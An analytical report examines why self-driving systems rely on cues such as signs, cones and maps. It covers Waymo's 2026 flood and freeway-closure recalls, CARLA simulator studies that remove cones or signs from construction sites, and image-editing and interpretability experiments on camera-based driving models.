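The software may have treated stopping as the greater risk, since a car that stops in a lane on a fast road may be hit from behind. Waymo limited the defect to higher-speed roads, which suggests that its cars did stop for similar water on slower ones. An earlier recall, concerning school buses, gives this explanation a little more support. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo updated its software in November 2025 so that it would no longer prioritise moving to avoid impeding other vehicles. An earlier version had therefore given too much weight to keeping traffic moving, at least around school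 buses, but the update came five months before the flood.

The software may also have been unable to tell how deep the water was. A camera records the water's surface, so a puddle can look much like a flooded dip in the road. Holes are hard to detect for a related reason. Waymo described the car as detecting only "potentially" impassable water.

Or the software may have given the map too much weight, since it relies on the map for permanent features of the road. If it treats a mapped lane as drivable by default, it may need stronger evidence to reject a doubtful surface there than elsewhere. Of the three explanations, only this one involves the car using a convention as a sign of safe ground. Waymo changed its maps after the accident, but that is weak evidence for this explanation, because editing the map is a quick way to keep cars off a road whatever the cause.

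The first two explanations could easily have combined. Suppose that the software estimates a probability *p* that the water is too deep, and assigns a cost *D* to entering deep water and a cost *S* to stopping. If it minimises expected cost, it stops only when

*pD* > *S*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *D* is 100 and *S* is 2 on a quiet street and 20 on a fast road. The car then stops if the software estimates the chance of deep water at more than 2% on the quiet street, or more than 20% on the fast road. At an estimate of 10%, it would stop for the water on the quiet street but drive into the same water on the fast road. Waymo described this pattern but has not published how its software makes this choice.

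Waymo could distinguish between the three explanations by replaying the recording with one thing changed at a time. Lowering the speed limit and removing any traffic behind the car would test the first. Supplying the true depth of the water would test the second, and withholding the map from the software that judges the surface would test the third. Waymo mentions no such tests in its filing.

### Forecasts as a stand-in for water

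On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and in places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. People had knowingly chosen the forecast and the location as proxies for floodwater, and the cars now relied on these without becoming any better at judging water themselves.

This was a reasonable emergency measure because Waymo could apply it within hours, and keeping a car away from a flood is safer than relying on hastily written software to recognise one. But it works only if the warning is issued before the road floods.

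During storms in Atlanta on 20 May, another empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Waymo told the local newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding had started before any flash flood advisory went out. The company said its weather monitoring also used inputs other than official alerts, so those must also have failed to keep the car away. It did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no forecast would predict.

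A passenger named Knudsen told AJC that her car got stuck in a flooded church parking lot when it tried to pull over for safety, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, she said, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. If her account is right, the problem was wider than the defect in Waymo's filing, because the first flood was in a parking lot rather than on a higher-speed road, and the car did not slow down for the second. It would also mean that the software either missed the water or judged it shallow. Robotaxis pull over when they cannot safely continue, but in this case pulling over took the car into more water.

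Waymo suspended service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Service in Atlanta resumed by the end of May. Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, told AJC (2026) that resuming then was premature, and that companies should have to demonstrate safe performance in bad weather before their cars carry passengers. She has a professional interest, but the Atlanta flood supports her argument because it had just shown that the weather controls could fail.

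Waymo said it was working on further software safeguards, according to Traffic Technology Today. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to submit an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo had apparently not done so by early December, so the public does not know whether its cars now stop for water they would previously have entered.

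### Past the signs and between the cones

Recall 26E035 covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that one car in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more on 19 April, drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones on the freeway. Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognise the signs.

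The workers and machinery may be far beyond the ramp, so a car's sensors may not detect them until it is already on the closed road. These cars probably drove as they would have without the signs, so their error was failing to follow a convention rather than relying on one.

Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made what it called operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

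Waymo did not name the other hazards. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, as saying the trouble started as the car approached a lane merge. The hazards may therefore have been vehicles moving over from neighbouring lanes, though this is a guess from one passenger's remark.

If it is right, it counts against the most obvious fix for reliance on conventions, which is to make the car prioritize physical dangers over markings. A merging truck is a physical danger, while lidar would correctly measure the gap between two cones as empty. The cones stood for people and equipment further along the lane, which the car might not yet have been able to detect. A car that always put detected hazards ahead of markings would sometimes drive into a work zone to avoid a truck.

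The two causes are hard to tell apart from outside the car. Suppose that the software estimates a probability *p* that a lane is closed, assigns a cost *w* to driving in a closed lane, and expects a cost *m* from staying where it is. It enters the lane if

*pw* < *m*.

Suppose *m* is 6 and *w* is 10, which are again invented numbers. If the software gives the closure a probability of only 50%, *pw* is 5, less than *m*, and the car goes in. Better recognition that raised *p* to 90% would keep it out, and so would raising *w* to 20 with *p* unchanged. A bystander couldn't tell whether *p* or *w* was too low, because the car would drive between the cones either way. Waymo's engineers could look up both values, if their software works at all like this, so the "and/or" may mean that different cars failed for different reasons.

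Most of the cars failed in groups, five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so if one handles a closure wrongly, the next probably will too, whereas human drivers who miss signs do not all misread the same one in the same way.

### What the June software changed

Waymo again restricted freeway driving on 19 May. Its safety board decided on 8 June to issue a recall, and the cars began receiving the new software on 16 June. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the update.

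The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones (raising *p*) and give them higher priority relative to other freeway hazards (raising *w*). The cars would also slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which limits the harm if recognition and priorities have already failed. Such failures were a concern in May. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple in San Francisco whose robotaxi accelerated through a construction zone with police in pursuit.

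Waymo also made changes outside the driving software. It improved how it identifies planned closures, presumably to route cars around them, and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

| | Floodwater | Freeway closures |
|---|---|---|
| First measure | Keep cars away at risky times and places | Restrict freeway driving |
| Software remedy | None published by early December 2026 | Better recognition, changed priorities, lower speed in construction zones |
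| What the measures depend on | Forecasts and maps | Signs, cones and notice of planned work |
| Likely gap | Water that arrives without warning | Work that nobody has marked or announced |

As Waymo described them, neither set of measures makes a car better at judging the ground itself. This matters more for floods, where the ground is dangerous, than for the freeway closures, where the lanes were presumably sound enough to drive on and the danger was to the people working in them.

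### The closures in October and November

The June software did not end the incidents. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The three cars that entered closed lanes on 9 November drove past cones to get there, according to the recall notice that Wilkins quotes.

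Waymo cars drove into closed lanes 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. These counts cannot show whether the June update helped, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and the reports give no freeway mileage for either period. Several cars probably also entered the same closure, so there were probably fewer separate sites than entries. The counts do show that the repair was incomplete. Waymo changed how its cars deal with closures after the April incidents, in June and on 6 November, and cars drove into closed lanes again after each change.

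California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The department's position is stronger because the eleven incursions, though few for a large fleet, have too much in common with the spring incidents to be isolated.

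Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the five areas where it offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. The company was still working on a remedy and kept the cars off freeways in the meantime, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

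None of the autumn entries caused a collision or an injury, so they do not count against Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Even if that claim is true, the cars could still have a serious weakness around closed lanes, because a crash rate leaves out the times a car entered a closure and no workers were in its path.

### Police officers and school buses

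On 6 November, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to Rivers. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo said this applied when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Reports of the I-280 incident do not mention a construction zone. If there was none, the improvement may never have taken effect, because the software had to recognise a construction zone before it responded properly to emergency vehicles.

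Waymo's other November recall is closer to a case of relying on a cue. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer directing traffic at an intersection until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car evidently stopped while it could detect the signal and moved when it could not, although whatever the officer was stopping it for may still have been there. In the intervention test's notation, *a*(1, 1) would be "stops" and *a*(1, 0) would be "drives on".

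This was not a controlled test, and the published accounts are too brief to show what else changed at that moment. But the fault resembles the one in Uber's software, which discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. A person told to stop by an officer remembers the instruction even when a passing van blocks the officer from view. Waymo finished updating its software for this problem on 6 November.

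In November 2026, NHTSA also opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's school bus update had worked, because most of the cars' illegal passes of stopped buses happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. Like the June freeway update, the bus update changed how the software ranked risks against each other. Such a change can work in the scenes that prompted it and fail in others, where the car must weigh different risks. This may explain why both problems came back, though Waymo has not said so.

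### Reading the signs and judging the ground

A robotaxi needs to recognise signs and judge the ground itself, and it needs to keep out of a lane when either ability gives it enough reason to. Better sign recognition would not have saved the car in San Antonio, where there was apparently no sign. In Phoenix, the surface of the closed freeway was probably fine, so even a perfect sense of the ground would not have kept the cars off it.

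Using both markings and the ground itself to detect danger reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose that a car has a separate check for each, and that each check misses one danger in 20 and raises a false alarm at one safe place in 1,000. If their errors are independent and the car responds to either check, it will miss only one in 400 of the dangers that either could detect. False alarms will almost double, to about two in 1,000. On a quiet street a false alarm may only delay a passenger, but on a freeway it can cause a crash, so the car needs a safer response than stopping in its lane. Waymo's June remedy includes two partial solutions, slowing down early and asking a remote worker for help.

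The two checks would make independent errors only if the engineers kept them separate. A ground check that starts from the map's lanes would tend to accept a flooded road for the same reason the route planner did. One trained mostly on roads where cones surround every work site might learn to recognise the cones instead of the damaged surface. In either case, the second check would add much less protection than the calculation suggests.

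Regulators have so far been more specific about road conventions than about the physical state of the road. California's motor vehicle department wants proof that Waymo's cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards before it lets them back on the state's freeways, according to Potter. In its letter on the flood recall, NHTSA asks Waymo only to describe its remedy. A suitable test would present a car with shallow and deep water that look alike, on both slow and fast roads, with no weather alert in force.

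## Simulated construction sites: what happens when the cones or the sign are removed

Any researcher can delete a traffic cone in a simulator and send the same car down the same road again, whereas only Waymo's engineers could replay the San Antonio flood with one thing changed at a time. Simulator experiments of this kind have produced the most direct evidence so far that driving networks learn to rely on conventions.

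Most of these studies use CARLA, a free simulator built on a video game engine and the standard one in academic driving research. CARLA generates the camera images and lidar readings a car would receive on a virtual street. It also stages events, called scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a parked car pulling into traffic. In its construction scenario, a large warning sign stands in the car's lane with cones behind it, and the car has to use the next lane to get around them. The sign and cones are conventions, but they are also solid objects, so a car that ignores them will hit them.

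### How CARLA scores a drive

*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) defines CARLA's main measure, the *driving score*, as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. If a car finishes its route but lets one scenario time out, which carries a factor of 0.7, it scores 70.

The *success rate* is the percentage of routes that a car completes without an infraction. Under the rule set out in *AutoAgent0* (2026), driving too slowly or leaving the route's lane does not count against the car, but a collision, a traffic violation or getting stuck does. Many researchers combine the driving score *D* and the success rate *S* in their harmonic mean,

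2*DS* / (*D* + *S*),

which is low if either of them is low. If a car finished every route but let one scenario time out on each, *D* would be 70, *S* would be 0 and the harmonic mean would be 0. A harmonic mean of zero therefore usually means that the car failed every route, not that it always crashed at once.

A car that crashes can get a higher driving score than one that stops. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, moved two parked cars closer together until they blocked the road. When the gap was too narrow to pass safely, SimLingo, a driving network that never stopped for the parked cars, had an average driving score of 52.2, while three systems that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. SimLingo scored higher because a car that pushes through completes more of its route.

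### Three edits to one construction site

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built *PlanT 2.0*, a driving network whose input is easy to edit, to find out why such networks fail. It is a *privileged planner*, meaning it gets the true positions of objects from the simulator instead of perceiving them. Each car, pedestrian or cone is given to the network as a box with a position, size, heading and speed, and the network outputs a path and a speed. It learned to imitate PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert program, from about 500,000 recorded moments. Its driving score on Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 short CARLA routes, was 92.4, close to the expert's 97.0.

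When a planner's input represents objects as boxes, an experimenter can remove a cone by deleting its box, without the traces that retouching a photograph can leave. If the planner then heads for an obstacle, poor vision cannot be the reason.

The researchers edited a construction site that blocked the car's lane. When they moved the whole site to the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if its own lane were blocked. It also swerved when they moved the site to the right of the road. When they left the site in the lane but removed the cones, the planner drove straight at the warning sign.

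In the notation of the intervention test, let *H* be 1 if something blocks the car's lane and *C* be 1 if there are cones. Then *a*(1, 1) and *a*(0, 1) are both "avoids" and *a*(1, 0) is "drives on", which is the pattern of a system that reacts only to the cue. The sign had no apparent effect, although it was big enough to block the lane by itself.

Gerstenecker and colleagues show one example of each edit and examine the path the network planned rather than a completed drive. A bad plan does not necessarily lead to a collision, because the network keeps replanning as the car moves.

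### A hundred matched pairs

The same three researchers then had networks drive in Fail2Drive, their benchmark of 200 routes averaging 219 metres. The routes form 100 pairs, and both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road with the same traffic. One is an ordinary CARLA route, and the other adds one of 17 new types of scenario, such as a construction site with parts missing or a deer crossing where a pedestrian usually would. Developers may not train on the new scenarios. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and a rule-based expert, and averaged the results of three runs.

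| System | Input | Success, ordinary routes | Success, changed routes | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
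| PlanT 2.0 | True positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | True positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 lost the most, even though it gets the true positions of objects, so better perception alone would probably not prevent the drop.

The weaker models started with lower scores, so their drops are hard to interpret. The researchers limited their detailed analysis to the four models that drove ordinary routes reliably: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. The scores below are harmonic means.

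### Cones for one model, a sign for another

When PlanT 2.0 controlled a moving car at construction sites without cones, it behaved as the edited plans had suggested, and its score fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ fell from 33.15 to 0 when the warning sign was missing. SimLingo fell only from 75.74 to 56.12.

PlanT 2.0 had learned to depend on the cones, and TransFuser++ on the sign. PlanT 2.0 would therefore fail at a construction site with a sign but no cones, while TransFuser++ would fail at one with cones but no sign. Testing both models at only one of these sites would miss the other model's failure.

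Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that TransFuser++ had overfitted to the shape of the construction site in its lidar readings, because SimLingo has no lidar and its performance dropped much less. This is plausible, but the two networks differ in many other ways, so a better test would be to delete the sign from the lidar readings but not the camera image. TransFuser++ was already failing most of these routes with the sign in place, so its fall to zero is less striking than PlanT 2.0's.

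Each figure comes from few routes. A hundred pairs across 17 types is about six per type, and the construction type includes several different edits. CARLA is also noisy. Bulat and colleagues got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 from two runs with identical settings. I expect noise on that scale to make a result like SimLingo's less certain, but it could hardly turn a perfect record into complete failure.

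Both models also reacted to a construction site in the neighbouring lane, although it did not block their path. PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre, and SimLingo slowed down and prepared to change lanes. PlanT 2.0 also swerved for a single mailbox on the centre line, about where a cone would stand. It receives both mailboxes and cones as boxes, so it may have been reacting to any small object in that position.

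### Obstacles that match no template

Other routes blocked the lane with large, plainly visible objects that CARLA's own scenarios never use as obstacles. On these routes, HiP-AD scored 11.44, PlanT 2.0 11.73, SimLingo 11.90 and TransFuser++ 22.78. In one example, the obstacle was clearly visible in the lidar readings, but TransFuser++ marked no object there.

Some routes closed the whole road with trucks, vans or hay bales. The car had to stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove the obstacle. PlanT 2.0's score fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

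The most extreme routes had a wall across the road, and four out of five walls carried a full-size photograph of a road. All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo planned a path along the road in the photograph and identified a car in it. TransFuser++ also hit the wall, although it uses lidar, which detects a printed wall just as it does a brick one.

The models also failed at the plain brick wall, and PlanT 2.0 receives no camera images, so the picture cannot fully explain the failures. In training, the models could drive around every static obstacle, so none of them had ever needed to stop and wait for one.

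Some networks can stop when familiar objects block the road. In the test with two parked cars, Bulat and colleagues found that TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs where the gap was too narrow, HiP-AD in 11, and SimLingo in none. Some of these networks may therefore be able to detect blocked space, but whether they do seems to depend on what blocks it.

### Where the models coped

The four models did much better on other kinds of change. The table gives the relative change in harmonic mean.

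| What the changed route required | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new behaviour, such as waiting at a closed road | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
| Steering around something unfamiliar | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for something unfamiliar | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

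On tasks that required slowing or stopping, the average drop was only 7.2%. Snow or stickers on a stop sign made no difference to three of the four models. SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of these routes, but mostly because it stopped too far from the line. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ tended to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat like a person's, but often missed pigs and crocodiles.

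The network has already learned the correct response to a deer crossing the road, because the deer moves through the scene as a pedestrian would. A hay bale across both lanes requires a response that the network never learned for static objects. This would explain why stopping was easy in one group of scenarios and nearly impossible in another.

The models were also good at ignoring irrelevant things, such as crowds on the sidewalk or a picture of a child on a bus stop, so they were probably not just swerving at anything unusual.

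Bulat and colleagues placed 14 objects, including a trampoline and a dog house, so that each reached half a metre into the lane. TransFuser++, SimLingo and HiP-AD passed every one without contact. This seems to contradict the low scores on unfamiliar obstacles, but there were about 8 metres of free road beside the objects, so a car in the middle of its lane might have cleared them without reacting.

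The rule-based expert's harmonic mean fell by only 1.7%, which shows that the changed routes were solvable. The researchers had extended the expert to handle these scenarios, so the result is not evidence that hand-written rules cope better with surprises. The expert can do badly in other scenarios, as when Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine at the edge of the lane and the expert hit it in all 36 runs, though there was always room to pass.

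### Why the networks learned the cue

CARLA's construction sites all follow one template, so the sign, the cones and the blocked lane always appear together. A network can fit the recordings equally well by reacting to any of them, just as the network in the star-and-moon experiment could sort its pictures by position instead of shape. The cue it learns probably depends on its design and sensors, which may be why PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser++ learned different ones.

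PlanT 2.0 had even less to learn from than the others. Gerstenecker and colleagues gave it static objects only from construction scenes, because CARLA had no other static obstacles that mattered for driving. The model therefore had no examples of a sofa or a fallen tree blocking a lane.

The expert also changed lanes along nearly the same curve each time, and PlanT 2.0 copied that curve. When the researchers moved the car closer to the obstacle, the planner did not turn more sharply, and its path ran into the obstacle.

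The network also used the car's own heading as a stand-in for a clear road. The expert pulled out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was clear, so in the recordings a car that had begun to turn always had a clear road. The researchers took four scenes with oncoming traffic and rotated the car by hand. Once it was turned about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, even though traffic was still coming. As with the dashboard light, the network had learned to treat a result of the driver's decision as its cause.

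A repetitive expert cannot be the only cause, because HiP-AD learned from a different expert, Think2Drive, and still scored only 11.44 on unfamiliar obstacles. The models had CARLA's small set of scenarios in common.

### Is the simulator to blame?

One could object that these failures come from CARLA rather than from driving networks, because real construction sites vary widely and a company with millions of miles of recordings has examples with no sign, too few cones or a digger in the way. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that some of the failures may be specific to CARLA's scenarios or to the expert.

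The work of Jaeger and colleagues partly supports the objection. CARLA describes a route as a series of target points in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart. When the researchers pushed a car out of its lane, its network steered toward the nearest point. This usually brought the car back, but if the next point lay beyond a bend, the car cut the corner into the oncoming lane. Real roads have no such points, so this shortcut is specific to the simulator. The remedies were more general. A network design that kept track of where things were in the scene reduced collisions with static objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. Adding shifted and rotated camera views, much as Pomerleau had done for ALVINN, reduced them to 0.10.

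Networks also do badly at sites more ordinary than those with Fail2Drive's printed walls and hay bales. For Safe2Drive, Sahu and colleagues used a state transport authority's guidelines to build 75 work-zone routes, with merges, detours and exits, in towns where the networks had trained. LEAD, a newer relative of TransFuser++, succeeded on 35% of them and SimLingo on 40%. Over all 100 Safe2Drive routes, LEAD's driving score was 39.95, compared with 94.70 on Bench2Drive, and SimLingo's was 41.00, compared with 85.07. The routes have no matched counterparts, so these drops may partly reflect harder roads, traffic or weather. Safe2Drive also runs in CARLA, so the concern about the simulator remains.

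Better evidence on that point comes from a policy used outside the simulator. In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) trained a steering network by trial and error in CARLA, then put it in a full-size car. Their first maps had only double lines on the road, and networks trained on them did not respond to single lines in real footage. Adding maps with single lines fixed the problem.

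In the same project, the simulator training rewarded the network for following straight lines between checkpoints. On one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that the line crossed a curb. The researchers noticed this fault only when the real car behaved in a similar way on the street.

Benchmarks built from real recordings also contain shortcuts. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera input with stored impressions from earlier drives at the same place, so it had no information about the current traffic or the colour of the lights. On NAVSIM, which uses recordings of real driving, the planner scored 91.1, against 93.7 with cameras. Each NAVSIM test lasts only four seconds, and the car's initial speed and acceleration often reveal that the human driver has already begun to brake. On Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, the car starts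 from a standstill and drives much further. There, the same change cut the driving score from 61.0 to 34.7.

The objection is probably right about the particular cues. PlanT 2.0 does not show that commercial robotaxis steer by cones, and the Waymo cars that drove between cones into closed lanes had a different fault. But the same mechanism can arise wherever a cue and a hazard nearly always appear together, as many do on real roads. Editing real camera images can test for it more directly.

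### Whether more variety helps

If a narrow set of examples causes the problem, a wider set should reduce it. Developers have varied the examples in several ways, with mixed results.

SimLingo's harmonic mean on Fail2Drive fell by 23.1%, even though it starts from a model trained on large collections of images and text, which presumably include far more kinds of object than CARLA does. Its written commentary did not reliably help either. When pedestrians walked along the road ahead, the commentary often described a car or cyclist that was not there, and SimLingo had a collision in 87% of those runs. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *BLUE* that generating text improved SimLingo's driving on 14.5% of Bench2Drive routes and worsened it on 23.6%.

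*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) describes a generator that produces over 100,000 combinations of route and scenario. The generator uses CARLA's predefined scenarios, so it places the same kinds of construction site in many more locations.

Training on recovery from mistakes has helped more. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, let SimLingo drive in CARLA and had an expert take over around collisions and near-collisions. They retrained the network on about 51,000 of these moments, mixed with some of its original data. Its success rate rose from 55% to 66% on Fail2Drive's changed routes and barely changed on the ordinary ones. It also began to stop at fully closed roads, which its training had not included. The researchers suggest it learned a general habit of slowing down when something blocks the path. However, they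 also replaced SimLingo's language model, and their figures for the original network match those published with Fail2Drive, so the replacement may account for part of the gain.

Scores on Fail2Drive have since risen further. *ROSE-Drive* (2026), a framework that adds runtime orchestration to existing driving models, lists a harmonic mean for its best entry of 95.1 on the ordinary routes and 91.4 on the changed ones. This drop of about 4% is much smaller than that of the original models.

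A network can score well on Fail2Drive and still fail to stop for an obstacle. BridgeDrive, one of the best learned planners on that benchmark, never stopped in the parked-car test of Bulat and colleagues, and it pushed one of the cars as far as 55 metres. Retraining can even remove a useful response. The same researchers tested a warehouse robot that stopped at blocked gaps between stacks of cartons in all 15 runs. After retraining on demonstrations from other aisles, it passed through every gap that was wide enough, but it drove into the stacks at the blocked gaps in all 15 runs.

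None of these studies isolates the effect of obstacle variety. Researchers could do so by training two copies of one network on the same number of recordings, one with CARLA's usual obstacles and the other with hundreds of kinds, and then testing both at construction sites without cones. If too little variety in training caused the failure, only the second copy should steer around the sign.

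## Adding and removing cues in real camera images

In CARLA, a researcher can delete a cone from the simulator's list of objects. To run the same test on a network that drives from real camera images, the researcher has to edit the images. Researchers did this in several studies published in 2026. They found that driving models respond to traffic lights and stop signs as well as to vehicles and people, and that many models respond only weakly to a person directly in their path.

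Most of the models are vision-language-action models that output a planned path, often with a written reason for it. Several studies tested Alpamayo, a family of such models from Nvidia.

### How to erase an object

Researchers use three programs to erase a parked van from a picture. The first finds the van, the second traces its outline, and the third, an *inpainting* model, fills the outlined area with what would plausibly be behind the van, such as road and a stretch of wall. The researchers then run the driving model on the original and edited pictures, keeping the car's past movement and any route instruction the same. If the planned path changes, the cause is either the missing van or a flaw in the edit.

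Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, measured the change in metres. Alpamayo produces several possible paths for each picture, so they averaged these into one. If that average path reaches point *p*ₜ at time step *t* in the original picture and *q*ₜ in the edited one, the shift over *T* steps is

(1/*T*) Σ |*q*ₜ − *p*ₜ|,

the average distance between the two paths. A large shift means that the object influenced the plan, but the new path could be either safer or more dangerous.

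### Traffic lights, buses and a tennis racket

Panda and colleagues built Counter-nuScenes from 210 busy scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. They erased each detected object in turn, which gave 3,062 pairs of pictures. The table shows the average shift in Alpamayo 1's path for the five most common kinds of object.

| Object erased | Number | Average shift |
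|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m |

Erasing a traffic light moved the path slightly more than erasing a person, even though a light is a convention and cannot hurt anyone. A car should obey traffic lights, so this is not in itself a shortcut. Erasing a red light also moved the path more than erasing a green one (0.76 metres against 0.23), although the researchers could determine the colour of only 119 lights. Many of the cars were presumably parked or far away, which would lower the average for cars, so the table does not show that a light affects the path more than a car directly ahead does.

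Only eight stop signs appeared, too few for a reliable average, but a stop sign was the most influential object in two scenes. Panda and colleagues list no results for cones, curbs or lane lines.

The results for single objects were unstable. Across three runs with different random seeds, fewer than 6% of objects kept the same rank within their scene, and only about 40% of those in the top three stayed there. In one scene the most influential object was a tennis racket. Panda and colleagues found that 49.3% of removals brought the model's best path closer to the one the human driver took. They suggest that the model was not simply responding to the most safety-critical objects. But random changes to the path would also bring it closer about half the time, so this figure could be mostly noise.

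### Features inside a driving network

A change in the path does not show what happened inside the network. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, looked for internal signals that respond to particular things in the scene. They built a small network and trained it on 250,000 samples from Waymo's public dataset to plan a path from the front camera, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (left, right or straight).

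The network's state just before it outputs a proposed path is a list of 384 numbers, each of which may respond to several unrelated things. The researchers trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to represent this state with at most 24 active features at a time, hoping that each feature would correspond to one recognisable thing.

Researchers used an image editor to make 615 altered pictures. They changed the colour of a traffic light in 329, added a pedestrian in 145, and added a stop sign in 46. Turning one green light red changed the driving system's plan from driving on to a full stop. Adding a stop sign shortened the planned path in one example but barely shortened it in another, although the sign was clearly visible.

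If a feature that responds to stop signs also causes braking, amplifying it by hand should make the network brake harder. For images edited to add stop signs, add pedestrians or turn lights red, amplifying a feature changed braking in the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was only 0.17. Many features that respond to these things therefore have little effect on whether the car stops for them.

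Gagvani and colleagues also ran 9,000 pictures through the network, each with three route instructions and two histories of motion. The instruction and history alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. Some of this is appropriate, since a left turn needs a different plan from a right turn. But a network whose state depends so heavily on recent motion could easily learn to continue what the car was already doing, a shortcut that Wen and colleagues had found in imitation learning.

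The researchers allowed edits only to traffic lights, stop signs and pedestrians. Waymo's dataset includes construction scenes, so they could have erased cones from the same recordings.

### What the edit itself can change

Image editors often make mistakes. *TrafficImag* (2026) reports that, in tests on roadside camera images, the editor GPT Image 2 succeeded in 90.0% of attempts to remove vehicles and 76.7% of attempts to insert them. Insertion is harder because the new vehicle has to fit the lane, match the lighting and be correctly hidden behind whatever stands in front of it. In one of Gagvani and colleagues' failed edits, the program added a stop sign in an odd place and also deleted some parked cars.

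In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) had five people rate the work of three programs that erase objects from images. They chose the program with the highest average rating, 4.61 out of 5. It also removes shadows and reflections, which could otherwise reveal that a vehicle had been there. The researchers checked the results by eye and discarded bad ones, such as a picture in which the red glow of the taillights remained after the car was gone.

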